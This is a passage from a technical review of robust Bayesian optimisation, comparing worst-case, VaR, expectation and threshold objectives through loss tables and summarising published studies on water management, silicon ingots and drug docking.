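A has the highest worst case, B the highest VaR at 0.1, C the highest expectation and D the highest best case. Suppose the worst case counts but the grower maximised VaR. The grower then plants B, whose worst payoff is −10, when A would have guaranteed 5, so the loss is 15. The other entries follow in the same way:

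| Objective optimised | Worst case counts | VaR at 0.1 counts | Expectation counts | Best case counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (plants A) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| VaR at 0.1 (plants B) | 15 | 0 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Expectation (plants C) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Best case (plants D) | 5 | 6 | 2.2 | 0 |

Maximising VaR when the worst case counts loses 15, while maximising the worst case when VaR counts loses only 1. Losses are smallest in the expectation column, where none exceeds 2.2, because a bad result in rare weather has little effect on an average.

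All the entries are in hundreds of euros per hectare, but they measure different kinds of loss. A loss of 2 in the expectation column means the grower earns 2 less per season on average. The loss of 15 occurs only in $w_1$, about once in 20 seasons, and B still earns 0.7 more per season than A on average.

### When two objectives conflict

Let $x_F$ be the best design under objective $F$ and $x_G$ the best under $G$. Adding the loss from each mistake and rearranging gives

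$$[G(x_G) - G(x_F)] + [F(x_F) - F(x_G)] = [F(x_F) - G(x_F)] - [F(x_G) - G(x_G)].$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the two scores at one design minus the gap at the other. B's VaR is 16 above its worst case, and A's two scores are equal, so the two losses, 15 and 1, add up to 16.

Two objectives therefore conflict only if the gap between them varies between designs. If any given weather adds the same amount to every design's payoff, so that $f(x,w) = g(x) + h(w)$, the gap is the same for every design. All four objectives then have the same best design, and every entry in the loss table is zero.

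The bounds on the distance between VaR and the expectation also bound these losses. At $\alpha = 0.1$, VaR is at most three standard deviations below the mean and a third of a standard deviation above it. C's standard deviation is 2 and B's is about 3.6, so the two losses can add up to at most $3 \times 2 + 3.6/3 = 7.2$. Their actual total is 4.3.

The sizes of these losses depend on the invented payoffs and on which designs are available. If B's worst payoff were −1,000, maximising VaR would lose 1,005 when the worst case counts and 50.8 when the expectation counts. A fifth dose that earned 5 in $w_1$ and 6 in all other weather would match A's worst case and B's VaR, so a grower who used it would lose nothing on either objective and 1.05 on the expectation.

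### Fixing the payoff instead of the probability

The probability-threshold objective scores a design by its chance of reaching a target $h$:

$$F(x) = P(f(x,w) \ge h).$$

This is the reverse of VaR, and the two are linked by

$$P(f \ge h) > 1-\alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \text{VaR}_\alpha(x) \ge h \;\Rightarrow\; P(f \ge h) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the first step, if payoffs below $h$ have a total probability less than $\alpha$, then no number below $h$ satisfies the VaR condition. For the second, if no number below $h$ satisfies the condition, then $P(f \le b) < \alpha$ for every $b < h$, so payoffs below $h$ have a total probability of at most $\alpha$.

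B is the only design whose VaR at 0.1 is at least 6. By the first step, every other design has at most a 90% chance of reaching 6, and by the second, B has at least a 90% chance. A grower who sets the target at 6 therefore chooses B again, unless another design ties with it at exactly 90%.

B, the design most likely to reach 6, also has the highest VaR at any level between 0.05 and 0.20. Its chance of reaching 6 is 95%, and the next highest is C's, at 80%, so only B has a VaR of at least 6 at these levels.

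Here are the chances of reaching five different targets:

| Target $h$ | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 80% | A and C |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | A |
| 6 | 0% | 95% | 80% | 20% | B |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | C |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | D |

As the target rises from 4, the chosen design changes from A to B, then C, then D, the same order as when $\alpha$ rises. Easy targets produce ties, and every design scores zero when the target is above 15. Like VaR, this objective ignores how far a payoff falls short, so the grower can also lose 15 by using a target of 6 when the worst case counts.

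### Studies that score designs in more than one way

Xiong (2016), in *Personalized Optimization for Computer Experiments with Environmental Inputs*, used six artificial cost functions to compare the design that minimises expected cost with the one that minimises worst-case cost. Xiong plotted both costs for each design. Two of the functions are simple enough to solve directly.

The first is $2|x^3 - w| + e^w(x - 2w)^2$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w$ is uniform over the same range. Lower scores are better here:

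| Objective minimised | Chosen $x$ | Expected cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.85 | **1.24** | 4.33 |
| Highest cost | 0.99 | 1.52 | **2.88** |

Minimising the expected cost makes the highest cost 50% higher than necessary. Minimising the highest cost makes the expected cost 22% higher than necessary.

The second function is the smaller of $3 - 2x + 3w$ and $3 + 2x - w$. The designs $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ tie for the lowest expected cost, at 2.5, but the highest cost is 3 at $x = 0$ and 4 at $x = 1$. A designer who looks only at the expectation could pick either one. Using the worst case to break the tie selects $x = 0$, which has the lower maximum cost and the same expected cost.

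Sometimes the objectives agree. Xiong also gives the cost $(x-w)^2$, again with uniform $w$, and $x = 0.5$ minimises both the expected cost and the highest cost. This agreement depends on the distribution of $w$. If the mean of $w$ were 0.2, the design with the lowest expected cost would be $x = 0.2$, and its highest cost would be 0.64 instead of 0.25.

Researchers in water management have studied the same question, though not with Bayesian optimisation. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, ranked the same options under different robustness measures in three case studies: Adelaide's water supply, a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. They set out conditions under which two measures should rank options alike, and confirmed these conditions in the case studies.

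Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, simulated the operator of Lake Como, who must balance irrigation against flood control as the climate changes. Performance varied considerably across the robustness measures. Assuming the wrong attitude to risk biased the simulation of the operator's decisions and generally made the system look worse than it was. They recommend that climate studies treat the definition of robustness as another uncertain parameter.

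### A poor objective or a poor search

All the losses so far assume that the designer finds the best design under the chosen objective. A real search has a limited budget and may recommend some other design $\hat{x}$. If the designer optimises $F$ but $G$ counts, the total loss has two parts:

$$G(x_G) - G(\hat{x}) = \underbrace{[G(x_G) - G(x_F)]}_{\text{objective}} + \underbrace{[G(x_F) - G(\hat{x})]}_{\text{search}}.$$

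The first part is an entry in the loss table, and more tests can't reduce it. The second part goes to zero as the search approaches $x_F$.

The search part can also be negative, because a better search can leave the grower worse off when it optimises the wrong objective. Suppose the worst case counts, but the grower is maximising VaR and the budget runs out while A still looks best. The objective part is 15 and the search part is −15, so the grower loses nothing. With a larger budget, the search would find B and the grower would lose 15.

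Rescoring every dose under the right objective after the search removes the loss caused by scoring doses under the wrong one. Any remaining loss comes from the search, which may, for example, have left the model inaccurate in the weather that matters for the right objective.

Some studies isolate the effect of one factor. Cakmak and colleagues gave every method the same VaR or CVaR objective, so when theirs needed less than half as many tests as standard methods, the reduction came entirely from the search. Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested three methods that consider robustness to different degrees during the search on three versions of the lake problem, a standard test case about pollution. The more a method considered robustness while searching, the more robust its solutions were. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025) study how the optimisation method, robustness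 measure and scenarios jointly affect water management, and advise choosing the method and measure to suit the purpose.

### Nine search rules and three objectives

The broadest comparison of search rules for robust Bayesian optimisation is in Inatsu's 2025 paper, which tests nine of them:

| Search rule | Built for | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | No particular objective | 1 |
| Pair with the highest variance | Learning $f$ everywhere | 1 |
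| Bayesian quadrature with expected improvement | Expectation | 1 |
| BPT-UCB | Chance of reaching a target | 2 |
| Bounding-box method | Any of the measures | 2 |
| Inatsu's randomised algorithm | Any of the measures | 2 |

Where there are two versions, one uses the $\beta$ from the theory and the other uses a smaller fixed value. Inatsu ran all nine on three objectives: the expectation, the chance of reaching a target, and the expectation minus a multiple of the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the payoff from its mean).

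The third objective favours designs whose performance varies little. In the table of designs A to D, C has a mean of 7 and a mean absolute deviation of 1.6, while A has a mean of 5 and no deviation. C ranks first for multiples of the deviation up to 1.25, and A ranks first above that. Inatsu used multiples of 1, 4 and 8 on the artificial functions and 4 on the real data.

| Problem | Design variables | Environmental variables | Pairs $(x,w)$ | Tests per run |
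|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function | 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 300 |
| Himmelblau's function | 2 | 2 | 50,625 | 300 |
| Sum of four random functions | 3 | 3 | 117,649 | 300 |
| Silicon ingot | 2 | 2 | 6,336 | 500 |

The model's kernel matches the true function only in the first problem. Each run started from one random test, and Inatsu averaged the regret over 100 runs.

The silicon data are carrier lifetimes, a measure of silicon's quality for solar cells, taken at points across the surface of an ingot. Inatsu divided 6,336 of these points into 64 rectangular patches of 99 points each. The design variable is the centre of a patch, and the environmental variable is the position within it, with all positions equally likely. Maximising the expectation therefore means finding the patch with the highest average lifetime. The 500 tests amount to about 8% of the points.

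On the artificial functions, random testing and testing at the highest variance did badly under every objective. The quadrature rule and BPT-UCB worked well on the objectives they were built for, but neither did well enough on the two-dimensional function when the objective was the mean minus the deviation. The randomised algorithm did at least as well as the alternatives in most cases, and about as well as they did on the silicon data.

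These results measure only the loss from choosing tests with a different objective. Inatsu changed the rule for choosing tests but still based the final recommendation on the objective that counted. On the third objective, the quadrature rule chose tests to find designs with a high mean, but the program then recommended the design with the best estimated mean minus deviation. A user who maximised the expectation throughout would instead have recommended the design with the highest estimated mean, and the experiment doesn't show how much more they would lose by doing so.

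Inatsu also concludes that randomising $\beta$ does not by itself improve practical performance much. With 2,500 pairs, $\sqrt{\beta}$ averages about 4.2 in the randomised algorithm, while in the bounding-box method with its theoretical $\beta$ it rises from 4.8 to 6.7 over 300 tests. The versions of both methods that fix $\sqrt{\beta}$ at 3 did well in many cases, so much of the practical gain may come from using a smaller $\beta$.

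The fixed-$\beta$ version of Inatsu's algorithm got stuck when maximising the average of Himmelblau's function. It did better when Inatsu repeated the experiments with random, uncontrollable $w$, because the random conditions forced it to explore more.

### The docking study

Inatsu and colleagues tested the bounding-box method on their drug-compound problem, using simulations of how well each compound binds, or docks, to the protein KAT1. The 429 compounds had 920 isomers in total, with up to 10 each. Each simulation scored one isomer at two sites on the protein, and the aim was to find the Pareto front for the two sites.

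They scored each compound by its worst isomer, by the average over its isomers, and by the lowest weighted average over an ambiguity set, in which at most an eighth of the total weight moves away from equal weights. A compound with two isomers that score 4 and 8 at a site has a worst case of 4, an average of 6 and a lowest weighted average of 5.5. A compound with only one isomer has the same score under all three.

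They ran the search 920 times for each objective, starting from a different isomer each time. By the following number of tests, every one of the 920 runs had found the true front:

| Objective at both sites | Tests | Share of all 920 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst isomer | 425 | 46% |
| Lowest weighted average | 465 | 51% |
| Average | 481 | 52% |

No other method managed this from every starting point within 500 tests. The bounding-box method needed about half as many simulations as an exhaustive search. Requiring success from every starting point is a demanding criterion because it depends on the slowest of the 920 runs.

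Optimising the worst case took 56 fewer tests than optimising the average, but this doesn't show that the worst case is easier to optimise. Each objective has its own front, and some fronts are harder to find than others. The difference also comes from a single set of compounds.

In a separate test, Inatsu and colleagues examined how a badly chosen model affects the search, using two artificial functions, each with 4,096 pairs $(x,w)$ and the average as the score. With the correct kernel, $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$ was large enough. When they set the prior variance to a tenth of its true value, even $\sqrt{\beta} = 3$ was too small. The model's prior standard deviations were then about a third of their correct values, so intervals that looked wide were too narrow.

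### The missing comparisons

No published experiment in Bayesian optimisation seems to optimise each of the four objectives on the same function and score every chosen design on all four. Most papers report regret on the objective their own method optimises. The wind-power experiment of Kirschner and colleagues is a partial exception because they also scored StableOpt by revenue. However, StableOpt differs from the other methods in both its objective and its search rule, so its poor result can't be attributed to either alone.

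Inatsu's comparison also leaves out VaR, CVaR and the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the general algorithm can compete with V-UCB, CV-UCB or StableOpt on the objectives they were built for. For the expectation, there is some encouraging evidence from an artificial problem with two averages to maximise, where the bounding-box method did about as well as a specialised Bayesian quadrature method.

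Researchers could fill some of these gaps without running another test. The docking scores for all 920 isomers already exist, so it would be easy to check how many compounds on the worst-case front are also on the front for the average. The silicon data contain all 99 measurements for each of the 64 patches, which is enough to compute all four scores exactly and build a loss table from a real material. Researchers could then run each algorithm on the same data and score its recommendations on every objective to see how much of the loss comes from the search.
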